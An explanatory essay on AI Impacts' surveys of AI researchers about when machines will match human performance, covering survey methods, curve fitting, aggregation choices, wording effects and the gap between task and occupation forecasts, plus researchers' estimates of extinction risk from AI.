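# How AI Impacts and Katja Grace interpret disagreement and inconsistency in their surveys of AI researchers

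## The surveys and the form in which researchers answered

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a recurring survey in which researchers who publish at leading artificial intelligence (AI) venues estimate when machines will be able to outperform people at all work. Each respondent spreads probability over time instead of naming a single year, giving, for example, a 10% chance within six years and a 50% chance within twenty. Respondents would be overconfident if their ranges were narrower, or their probabilities more extreme, than events justify. For example, a forecaster is overconfident if they are 90% sure of things that happen 60% of the time.

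Nobody can yet run that check on a forecast for 2047, so the evidence has to be indirect. It comes from how much respondents disagree, how much their answers change when the organisers reword a question, and how predictions about nearer milestones turned out. All of this evidence depends on exactly what the researchers answered and in what form. The headline dates make this look more obvious than it is.

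AI Impacts, a small research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs the survey. Katja Grace has led every round so far. She co-founded the organisation and heads its research team (Pillay 2024, in TIME).

### Three rounds, 2016 to 2023

For the first survey in 2016, the organisers wrote to people who had published the year before at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, the two big machine-learning conferences. Of those contacted, 352 people (21%) answered. Grace, Salvatier and their co-authors reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018).

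The second round ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022. The team sent it to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, because they were sharing their address list with another survey. Of those contacted, 738 (17%) responded, and 73% of the respondents finished the survey.

In October 2023 the team expanded the pool from two venues to six by adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded at a much higher rate than people offered nothing, so the team offered the payment to everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

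Two papers titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* report the 2023 results. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) is a preprint, posted in January 2024 and revised that April. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, has two more authors and a different author order, and reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds together. The journal version is the one to quote for AI Impacts' current interpretation of its results. Its introduction describes the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course.

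The response rate was 15%. Grace and colleagues compare this with a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The rate is therefore ordinary for a survey of this size, though that alone does not settle whether the researchers who did not respond hold different views.

The wider pool could also make 2023 hard to compare with earlier years, since a change in the average might just reflect a change in who was invited. Grace and her coauthors checked this by splitting the 2023 sample into people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had not. The two groups' 50% dates differed by about three months for machines doing every task and by about six years for machines doing every occupation. Both differences are small compared with the changes between rounds.

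### Two descriptions of human-level AI

The survey asks about human-level performance in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard than people can and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

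Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. They concern what machines could do and at what cost, not whether the machines are adopted. A respondent who expects HLMI in 2040 could therefore consistently expect most people still to have jobs in 2050, because employers are slow, regulators forbid the machines, or customers prefer people.

Taken literally, HLMI and FAOL look like nearly the same event, so the gap between the dates respondents give for them is one of the survey's odder results. But the two questions are presented differently. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they think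 will be among the last to be automated and estimate when that will happen.

### Two formats for one belief

A cumulative curve can show someone's belief about when a milestone will arrive. Years run along the bottom, and the height of the line at each year is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. The line never falls, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. If the person is sure of the date, the line stays near zero and then rises steeply within a few years, while if they are very unsure, it rises gradually over many years. If they think the milestone may never arrive, the line levels off below 100%.

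The survey has two formats, and in both, respondents give three points on the line instead of drawing it.

The survey asks the HLMI question in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, it supplies the chances (10%, 50% and 90%) and the respondent fills in the number of years. An invented respondent answering in October 2023 might write 6, 20 and 46, meaning a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029, a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2069. In the fixed-years format, the survey supplies the years (10, 20 and 40 from now) and the respondent fills in the chances. With the same beliefs, this person would write 20%, 50% and 85%, for 2033, 2043 and 2063. All of these points lie on one curve, so the format would make no difference for a perfectly consistent respondent, but among real respondents the fixed-years format gives later dates.

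(The last fixed year is 50, not 40, for the other milestones. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, which they kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

The formats also differ in how much they show about a person's uncertainty. With fixed probabilities, our respondent has stated a 40-year range, with an 80% chance that HLMI arrives between 2029 and 2069. With fixed years, we see only part of the range, because the respondent has put 15% on "after 2063, or never" without saying how that 15% is spread. We see even less of the range for a sceptic who answers 2%, 5% and 15%. That person has left 85% of the probability beyond the last year in the question and has never stated a 50% year. Any 50% year later reported for them comes from the curve that an analyst fits through the three points.

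### Who saw which question

The organisers randomly assigned half the respondents to each format, and each person kept the same format throughout the survey to limit confusion. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question with fixed probabilities and 837 with fixed years. The organisers also randomly assigned respondents to either HLMI or FAOL, and received 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Each respondent was also asked about four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, which produced about 250 estimates per task.

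Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the counts are low because most questions went, by design, to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Some readers have thought that respondents were skipping questions, but on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

Because the surveys assigned questions at random, a large gap between the groups' average answers must come from the questions rather than the people. But the surveys can reveal few contradictions within one person's answers, because no respondent forecast the timing of HLMI in both formats, and none forecast the timing of both HLMI and FAOL. When people say that AI researchers contradict themselves about timing, they are comparing similar groups of researchers. It is fair to infer that many individuals would have answered differently if they had received the other version, but the surveys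 can't identify which ones.

Some respondents contradicted themselves by giving probabilities that fell over time, such as a 40% chance within ten years and 30% within twenty. The team treated these as errors and in 2023 removed 555 such answers, from 206 people, out of 17,793 answers on milestones. The team kept answers of "never", entered them as 100,000,000 years, and found that the exact size of that number did not affect the results.

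### The headline years

AI Impacts combines the thousands of triplets by fitting a curve to each person's three points, averaging the curves across both formats, and finding the years at which the average reaches 10% and 50%. It calls the result the aggregate forecast. The table gives these years for all three rounds, as Grace and colleagues report them, with the number of answers used for each.

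| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 counts include answers later removed as invalid. The journal paper gives the 2016 FAOL date as 2136 at one point in its text and 2138 in its table, but the difference is too small to matter here.

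The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI barely moved in the six years between the first two rounds, then moved thirteen years earlier in the roughly fourteen months before the third. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain this shift. Among people who answered with fixed probabilities, a test that discounts extreme answers estimated the shift at 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The FAOL date also moved earlier, by 48 years, but the equivalent interval is much wider, from 13 to 62 years. I am wary of reading much into the 2016 FAOL figures, which rest on fewer than a hundred people.

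The 50% dates for FAOL have another weakness. The last year in the fixed-years format was 2073, but the aggregate forecast does not reach 50% until 2116. For respondents who answered in that format, all probabilities after 2073 come from the curves fitted to their answers.

### Later rounds

Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for something newer than the 2023 figures, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. The methods FAQ, which Grace wrote after the journal paper appeared, also describes them as "coming soon". By early December 2026, no results from that round or any later one had been found. The latest available figures therefore come from answers given in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

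## Evidence from the answers: individual uncertainty, disagreement and the averaged curve

The aggregate forecast for HLMI rises slowly, from a 10% chance by 2027 to 50% by 2047. A group can produce a curve this gradual even if each member is fairly sure of a date, as long as the members are sure of different dates. Only wide individual forecasts count against the charge of overconfidence, and the averaged curve doesn't show how wide those are. To find out, we have to go back through the steps that turn answers into a curve.

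### From three numbers to a curve

Before analyzing the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues removed the answers with falling probabilities. They also removed 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Someone who writes 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 50 years may be dividing 100% among the dates instead of saying how likely the milestone is by each one. The team also dropped answers that were incomplete or had no usable number. In total, they removed about 8% of the answers on milestones. The 2022 analysis had replaced "never" with the latest date that any other respondent gave, rather than with 100,000,000 years.

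Grace, Salvatier and colleagues next fitted a gamma distribution to each individual forecast in the first survey (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017), and they did the same in later rounds. A gamma distribution is a probability distribution over positive times, defined by a shape k and a scale θ, with θ measured in years. Its density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), its mean is kθ, and its standard deviation is √k × θ. A larger scale stretches the distribution over more years, and a larger shape makes it narrower relative to its mean. A computer finds the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the respondent's three stated probabilities and the heights of the cumulative curve at the corresponding times.

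For example, the median answers to the 2023 HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts published on its site. (These are three separate medians, so possibly nobody gave all three answers.) A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 years gives probabilities of about 10%, 50% and 88.4% at those years, and the squared errors, measured in percentage points, add up to about 2.5. With shape 1.6 and scale 15.5 years, the probabilities are 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5%, and the sum falls to about 0.7. Further adjustment barely reduces the sum, so the computer would stop around there.

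From then on the fitted curve represents the person's belief, though respondents never see it. Grace (2022), announcing the second survey's results on the forum LessWrong, called these curves "attempted reconstructions" of people's probabilities. They can't reproduce every belief, because every gamma curve eventually gets to 100%. A sceptic who thinks HLMI may never arrive therefore receives a curve that rises very slowly but still gets there.

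Finally, the team takes the mean of all the respondents' curves at each year, weighting them equally. If three people's curves stand at 90%, 40% and 5% in 2043, the aggregate for 2043 is 45%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the result as an equal mixture of the individual distributions. This is the forecast you would hold if you were going to adopt the view of one respondent, chosen at random, but didn't yet know whose.

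### Why a wide average can hide narrow forecasts

Suppose two people forecast HLMI. One centres on year 10, the other on year 60, and both are nearly certain, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of their averaged forecast has two parts:

total variance = average variance within respondents + variance between respondents' means

The variance within each respondent is 9. The two means lie 25 years on either side of year 35, so the variance between them is 625. The total variance is 634, so the standard deviation of the averaged curve is about 25 years. Two very unsure people, each centred on year 35 with a standard deviation of 25 years, would produce an averaged curve with the same centre and almost the same width as this extremely confident pair.

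With only two people, the shape of the averaged curve would show that they were each confident but disagreed. The confident pair's curve jumps to 50% around year 10, stays flat for decades and jumps again around year 60. With 1,714 respondents, whose dates fill the years in between, the steps blur into a smooth slope. The formula also means that the variance of the averaged curve is at least as large as the average variance of the individual curves. So the aggregate forecast could be suitably cautious even if most respondents were overconfident.

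The survey data can't go straight into the formula because some respondents answered "never." In 2023 the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Four answers of 100,000,000 years among the 875 respondents in that format are enough to produce such a mean, so percentiles are a safer measure for the raw answers. Averaging the heights of curves avoids the problem, because someone who answers "never" contributes a curve close to zero. A reader of the summary that AI Impacts posted on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how a mean could include people who think HLMI is impossible, and this method explains it.

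### How unsure individuals are, and how far apart

The table gives the answers Adamczewski reports for the 2023 HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format, in years from the survey. About 15% of respondents answered at or below the 15th percentile, and about 15% answered at or above the 85th.

| Chance of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
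| 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |

In the median column, the 10% and 90% dates are 45 years apart, which gives a rough idea of individual uncertainty. The middle row shows disagreement between respondents: the central 70% put their 50% dates between 7 and 50 years away, a span of 43 years. The spread between respondents is therefore about as wide as a typical respondent's own range. Everyone in the table answered the same question in the same format, so differences in wording can't explain the disagreement.

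Respondents disagreed so much that some gave an earlier date for a 90% chance of HLMI than others gave for a 50% chance. The 15th-percentile answer for a 90% chance was 15 years, while the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. About one respondent in seven thought HLMI was at least 90% likely by 2038, while half thought it was no more than 50% likely by then.

The table allows a rough test of whether respondents are overconfident, although a range of 45 years is not obviously narrow and a single outcome can't refute either a 90% or a 50% forecast. Each respondent's 10% and 90% dates enclose an 80% range, and if respondents are well calibrated, about 20% of such ranges should miss. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2041, 18 years after the survey and near the middle of what respondents expected. The roughly 15% whose 90% date was year 15 or earlier will have missed, as will the roughly 15% whose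 10% date was year 20 or later, which already makes about 30%. If HLMI instead arrives more than 50 years after the survey, about half the ranges will have missed.

This is weak evidence that the ranges are somewhat too narrow. The 20% is an average over many events, but HLMI is one event, and the respondents share most of their evidence about it. If it surprises one of them, it will probably surprise many, so a well-calibrated group could have a miss rate of 30% or even 50% on one question.

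A better argument from disagreement to overconfidence concerns how respondents should regard each other's forecasts. Respondents who think their colleagues are equally well placed to judge have no obvious reason to prefer their own forecast to one picked at random, so they should hold something like the aggregate. The aggregate is much wider than the typical forecast. The gamma curve for the median answers passes 20% in about year 9 and 80% in about year 38, while the 2023 aggregate for HLMI passes 20% in year 8 (2031) and 80% in year 87 (2110). Part of the extra width comes from the fixed-years answers, which the aggregate includes. By this argument, a respondent with the median answers is far too sure that HLMI will arrive this century if it arrives at all.

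The argument fails for anyone with good reason to think they know better than their colleagues. Some respondents presumably have such a reason, and a few may be right. But they can't all be better informed than one another, and we can't tell from the answers alone which of them are.

### How AI Impacts reads the spread

AI Impacts has consistently acknowledged the disagreement. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues report "a wide range of views on almost every question" and add that some of the strongest agreement was that many different futures seem possible. Grace was more blunt about the 2022 data, saying that almost every combination of a date and a probability had at least one respondent who roughly endorsed it.

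The published graphs show the spread as thin lines, each the fitted curve of one randomly chosen respondent. A thick line shows the aggregate, with a shaded band around it. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues made this band by bootstrapping. They drew a random sample from the original respondents, allowing repeats, recalculated the average curve, and did this 10,000 times. The band covers the middle 95% of the results for each year. It therefore measures how much the average might have differed with another sample of researchers, but does not directly measure how much researchers differ from one another.

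Grace and colleagues explain in the caption that the band for 2023 is narrower than the one for 2022 because the sample was larger, not because predictions had converged. There were nearly four times as many HLMI answers as in 2022. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the band would be about half as wide even if opinion were as spread out as before.

Adamczewski thinks the authors understand the band but that casual readers may not. He would replace it with shading that shows the range of individual curves. Shading 95% of those curves would fill almost the whole graph, so he uses the middle half. By his figures, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%. For 2103, the range was 25% to 100%. These figures pool the HLMI and FAOL questions and both formats, so some of the range comes from differences in the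 questions. Even so, I find them much more informative than a handful of thin lines, and they should appear next to any headline year.

Geography explains some of the spread in forecasts. In 2023, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. In 2016, the aggregate forecast was 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 for those who had studied in North America, but this gap isn't comparable to the 2023 one because it leaves out people who had studied in Europe and elsewhere. The 11-year gap is small beside the 43 years between the 15th and 85th percentiles for a 50% chance of HLMI, so most of the disagreement must lie within regions.

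Experience explains even less of the spread. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on HLMI forecasts in the 2023 survey, and the 2016 survey found none for citations or seniority either. If the most cited or longest-serving researchers had clustered around one date, we could have treated much of the spread as noise from people who know the field less well. The 2023 comparison is fairly weak evidence, because it split respondents into quarters of only 36 to 65 people and could easily have missed a modest effect.

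The team also asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". At most, the answers suggest that some respondents underestimate how unusual their views are. The reported disagreement seems low for a group this divided, but the question was about the *typical* researcher, so someone near the middle of a very wide spread could truthfully answer "not much", and nobody defined "a lot". If respondents didn't realise how much their colleagues disagree, they can't have allowed for it in their forecasts.

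### How much depends on the curve and the average

These conclusions would be shaky if the results depended heavily on the choice of a gamma curve. Adamczewski objects to that choice on principle. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly, but generally not three. The analysis therefore overrides some of what respondents said, and the earlier papers never justified using the gamma family.

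The fitting error was trivial in the worked example above, but it is severe in other cases. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This reduced the chance of a later date, or none, from one in ten to about one in five thousand. Adamczewski attributes such cases to the use of squared error, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, even though near 99% it completely changes the meaning of the forecast. When no gamma curve fits all three points, the computer tends to match two and fit the third poorly, and the third is always the 10% or the 90% point. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

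Adamczewski tried two fixes: replacing squared error with log loss, and using flexible curves that pass through all three points. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, the log loss is −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], which grows very large when q is close to 0 or 1 and p is far from it. A commenter on the AI Impacts summary had already asked why the team didn't use a distribution with three parameters. Adamczewski tested one, the generalised gamma, and found that it still couldn't match every triplet.

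Neither repair changed the aggregate much, so the gamma curve does little harm to the headline years. Most of the original fits were acceptable, but he admits that he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little. The curve is less reliable for individual uncertainty, because the bad fits are wrong at the two points that show how wide a person's range is. In the case above, the fit made the respondent look far more certain than they were. Raw answers are therefore a better guide to how confident people are than the thin lines on the graph.

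The choice of average matters more. Adamczewski's headline result uses the median height of the curves at each year, with half the curves above it and half below, instead of the mean. It also pools HLMI with FAOL. The table compares this result with his rerun of the original method.

| Question | Average | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
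| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, pooled | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 50% date for FAOL differs by six years from the published 2116 because of small differences in method.) The year 2843 is so late because people who think a milestone is extremely remote hold the mean down for centuries. The median doesn't depend on how remote they think it is. It starts below the mean, because in the early years most people give low probabilities and a minority gives high ones. It later overtakes the mean, when most people are nearly certain and a minority still isn't, so its curve is steeper. The pooled median rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 for the mean of HLMI alone, even though the pool includes the much later FAOL answers.

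The median of the same answers makes the group look more confident than the mean does. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it for convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities at each year gives the same curve as taking the median of the years at each probability. He has very high confidence only in showing the range of responses.

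There is a good case for using the mean. If one researcher in five is certain that HLMI will exist by 2035 and the other four give it no chance, the mean probability for 2035 is 20% and the median is zero. Anyone who thinks the minority might be right will prefer 20%. The mean takes every respondent's probability into account, and disagreement widens the final curve, as it should if we don't know whom to believe.

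Using the mean also implies a view about overconfidence, which Adamczewski shows by comparing the mean with a third method, the geometric mean of odds. This method gives extreme forecasts much more weight. When forecasts of 1% and 10% change to 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric method fails on the survey data because a single curve at 0% or 100% forces the result to that value, but it works if one first caps the extreme values. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean roughly matches the geometric version after one raises every probability below 10% to 10% and lowers every probability above 90% to 90%.

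In effect, the aggregate forecast already discounts respondents who say they are nearly certain. Adamczewski thinks it discounts them too much, and points out that the survey asks for 10% and 90% dates, which would be odd if nobody could be trusted beyond those levels. Whether the discount is too large depends on how often researchers are wrong when they are nearly certain, and we can't tell that from their answers about HLMI.

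## Evidence from randomised wording: similar questions, different dates

Researchers disagree widely about HLMI even when they answer the same question. When the organisers gave random groups differently worded questions, the groups' combined forecasts also differed, by as much as a century. This inconsistency is between groups, so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves.

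### Naming a year or naming a chance

In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away among people who answered with fixed probabilities and 34 years away among people who answered with fixed years, as Grace and colleagues report. Those figures come from fitted curves, but the raw answers differ just as much. The table puts the median answers for 2023, from Adamczewski, next to the 2016 ones, from Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*

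| Median answer | HLMI, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2016 | FAOL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | 50% | not asked | not asked |
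| Chance within 50 years | not asked | not asked | 3% | 10% |

In 2023, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years gave median answers of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. In 2016, the corresponding answers were 40 years for a 50% chance in the first format and a 30% chance within 40 years in the second.

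The 2022 survey shows the same pattern, and so do most of the narrower milestones. In the fixed-years format, the median forecast for retail salespeople was a 50% chance of automation by 2043. About 85% of the answers in the other format were earlier than that. Grace had also seen the effect before the first survey, when the team tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

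Grace and colleagues call the two formats "logically equivalent" but note that respondents gave quite different answers to them. Earlier forecasting research had found similar differences but had not clearly shown which format is more accurate, so the team averages over both to get the headline year of 2047.

The surveys don't show why the formats produce different answers. One plausible reason is that someone asked for the year when HLMI has a 90% chance of existing has to name a date when it is nearly certain, unless they think of writing "never". Someone asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years can much more easily enter a low number. The listed years may also suggest what timescale is reasonable.

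The 17-year gap between formats can't explain the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, even though the gap is larger, because both rounds used both formats. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years from the combined answers in 2022.

### Every task and every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is far bigger. In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast for FAOL reached 50% probability 77 years after the forecast for HLMI. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey (2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL).

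The organisers meant the two questions as two ways of asking about the same date. AI Impacts (2022) labelled the block of occupation questions "HLMI via jobs" in its questionnaire. If an occupation is a long, complicated task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL can't come after HLMI. Grace drew that conclusion in 2017 and described the gap as a large framing effect. Grace and colleagues are more cautious in the journal paper, where they write that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, which makes the gap surprising. They add: "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts."

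Besides the definitions, they point to the clause ruling out major disruption, which only the HLMI question has, and to the questions about particular occupations that come before the FAOL question.

The disruption clause would have to do an implausible amount of work. Suppose one person held both median views from 2023: a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years if nothing disrupts science, and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years, disruption or not. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, then

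10% ≥ (chance of no disruption) × 50%

so the chance of no disruption is at most 20%. This person would be at least 80% sure of a disruption big enough to hold up AI for decades. A former AI Impacts employee, writing on LessWrong in *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, also doubts this explanation. COVID didn't set AI back by decades, and most respondents probably didn't read the question closely enough for the missing clause to matter.

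The questions about occupations are a better candidate, because they make respondents think about hard cases before giving a date for FAOL. Someone asked directly about "every task" may picture a typical task instead of the hardest one. The LessWrong post suggests that the narrow tasks in the survey, which respondents mostly expected quite soon, could also have led them to give earlier dates for HLMI. This can't fully explain the gap, because it was already 77 years in the first survey, where the narrow tasks seem to have come after the HLMI question.

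Alternatively, respondents may have thought the two questions described different events. The 2024 preprint, but not the journal version, suggests two ways this could have happened, based on the team's experience of testing questions. One is that people took FAOL to mean that employers have actually adopted the machines, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". If so, they were predicting that firms would keep hiring people for half a century or more to do work that machines do better and more cheaply.

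The other suggestion is that people count physical work as part of an occupation but not as a "task". This fits surgeons better than AI researchers, whose work is mostly mental. In 2016, respondents from each of Europe, North America and Asia put the 50% date for automating AI researchers at least 80 years away, while the whole sample put HLMI 45 years away. So respondents as a group expected machines to do every task decades before they could do AI researchers' jobs.

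The former employee's best guess is that the word "task" is the problem. People may think of a task as narrow and well specified, while a job also includes vague, unwritten responsibilities. This explains the late date for AI researchers, and it would make respondents see FAOL as a harder milestone than HLMI, regardless of the definitions. It is probably the best single explanation, but the preceding questions may also have an effect, and the two effects could easily add up.

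A future round could settle much of this by asking some people for both dates. The existing data would also allow a partial test among people who saw the narrow tasks first. If those who happened to receive harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI, the examples must be influencing what "every task" brings to mind.

Whether the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates shows overconfidence depends on what explains it. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers for HLMI give an 80% range of 5 to 50 years. The 40-year date from the other format is well inside that range, so the range is wide enough to cover the format effect. The median 50% date for FAOL, 70 years, is outside it. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, a change of wording is enough to move the central estimate past the date by which respondents were 90% sure, and their ranges are too narrow. If respondents had two events in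 mind, the FAOL answers are not evidence about the width of their HLMI ranges.

### Extrapolating from a researcher's own area

The survey had a third way to estimate a date, without asking respondents for one. They named the area of AI they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. The team then calculated a date by assuming a constant rate of progress. For example, if an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the remaining three quarters would take another fifteen.

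In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, which Grace and colleagues compare with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The formula they print, time divided by the fraction covered, gives the total time, including the years already elapsed. If the 19 years was calculated this way, the remaining time is shorter, because the median respondent had worked in their area for five years. Grace and colleagues also consider the projections too long, because 60% of respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% in the first half.

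This is weak support for the earlier date. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it can't arrive until the slowest necessary area reaches human level, while the median projection describes an area in the middle of the range. Half of all areas could reach human level within 19 years and the last could still take 93. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that no particular share of areas corresponds to general human-level performance. Some of the areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and machines might do every task without most methods ever reaching human level. The team argues, more modestly, that it would be surprising if most people expected their own field to reach human level much earlier or much later than AI as a whole.

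### Extinction risk: a steadier answer

Some changes of wording barely affect the answers. In 2023 the team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for half the respondents it added work on bias to the list of examples. The two groups' answers were practically the same.

The questions about human extinction also gave fairly steady results. Each respondent received one of three versions, and AI Impacts reports these answers:

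| Probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from… | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the similarity of answers across questions, earlier surveys, regions and workplaces "appears to be robust evidence" that most AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk.

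The median answer was 5% for the first version and 10% for the second, which asked about extinction through losing control of AI. That is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so the second version should not get a higher probability than the first. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wonders whether this is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a more detailed story to be more likely than a simpler one that includes it. But thezvi also points out that the medians exaggerate the difference, because hardly anyone answers 7%. In the first version 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and in the second 51% did, which was just enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%. With 1,321 and 661 answers respectively, a difference of four percentage points could be chance.

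Round numbers can also hide differences, since the median stays at 5% whether 38% or 47% of people answer 10% or more. The means vary more. The question with five outcomes has a mean of 9%, little more than half the 16.2% for the first extinction question. If anything, its mean should be higher, because the question is conditional on HLMI existing and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction. Having to make five numbers add up to 100% may have lowered the answers. Still, a factor of two is small compared with the gaps in the timing questions, and it doesn't change the basic finding.

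An experiment that Grace and colleagues cite poses a more serious challenge. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI in different ways. People who saw example odds of unlikely events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who didn't. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* puts the factor at 750,000, which would reduce a 5% risk to one in 15 million.

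The AI Impacts questions don't test for this effect. They vary the cause, the time limit and the outcome, but they all ask for a percentage and none shows example odds. Consistent answers across them therefore can't rule out that people write "5%" when they mean a tiny probability, a worry Grace raises in the AI Impacts FAQ.

Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers have more quantitative training than the public and may be harder to sway. They also found that people were more pessimistic if they had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which presumably gave them more practice with small probabilities. Of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. They admit that this may be because worried people think about the subject more.

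Both replies are reasonable, but neither replaces the experiment. The surveys provide good evidence that most AI researchers will give 5% or more when asked for a percentage. No one yet knows whether they would stand by one in twenty after seeing the odds of some familiar rare accidents. A future round could easily test this by showing such examples to a random half of respondents.

### One date or two

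AI Impacts reports HLMI and FAOL separately so that readers can see the gap between them, but Adamczewski thinks most readers never see it. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. In his view, a single headline figure will spread whatever AI Impacts does, and publishing two makes it easier for people to pick the one they like.

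He therefore pools the answers into the single curve that reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103, resampling those about FAOL so that both questions carry equal weight. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. But he has a good reply to anyone who objects to mixing answers from different wordings, since AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers in every headline year.

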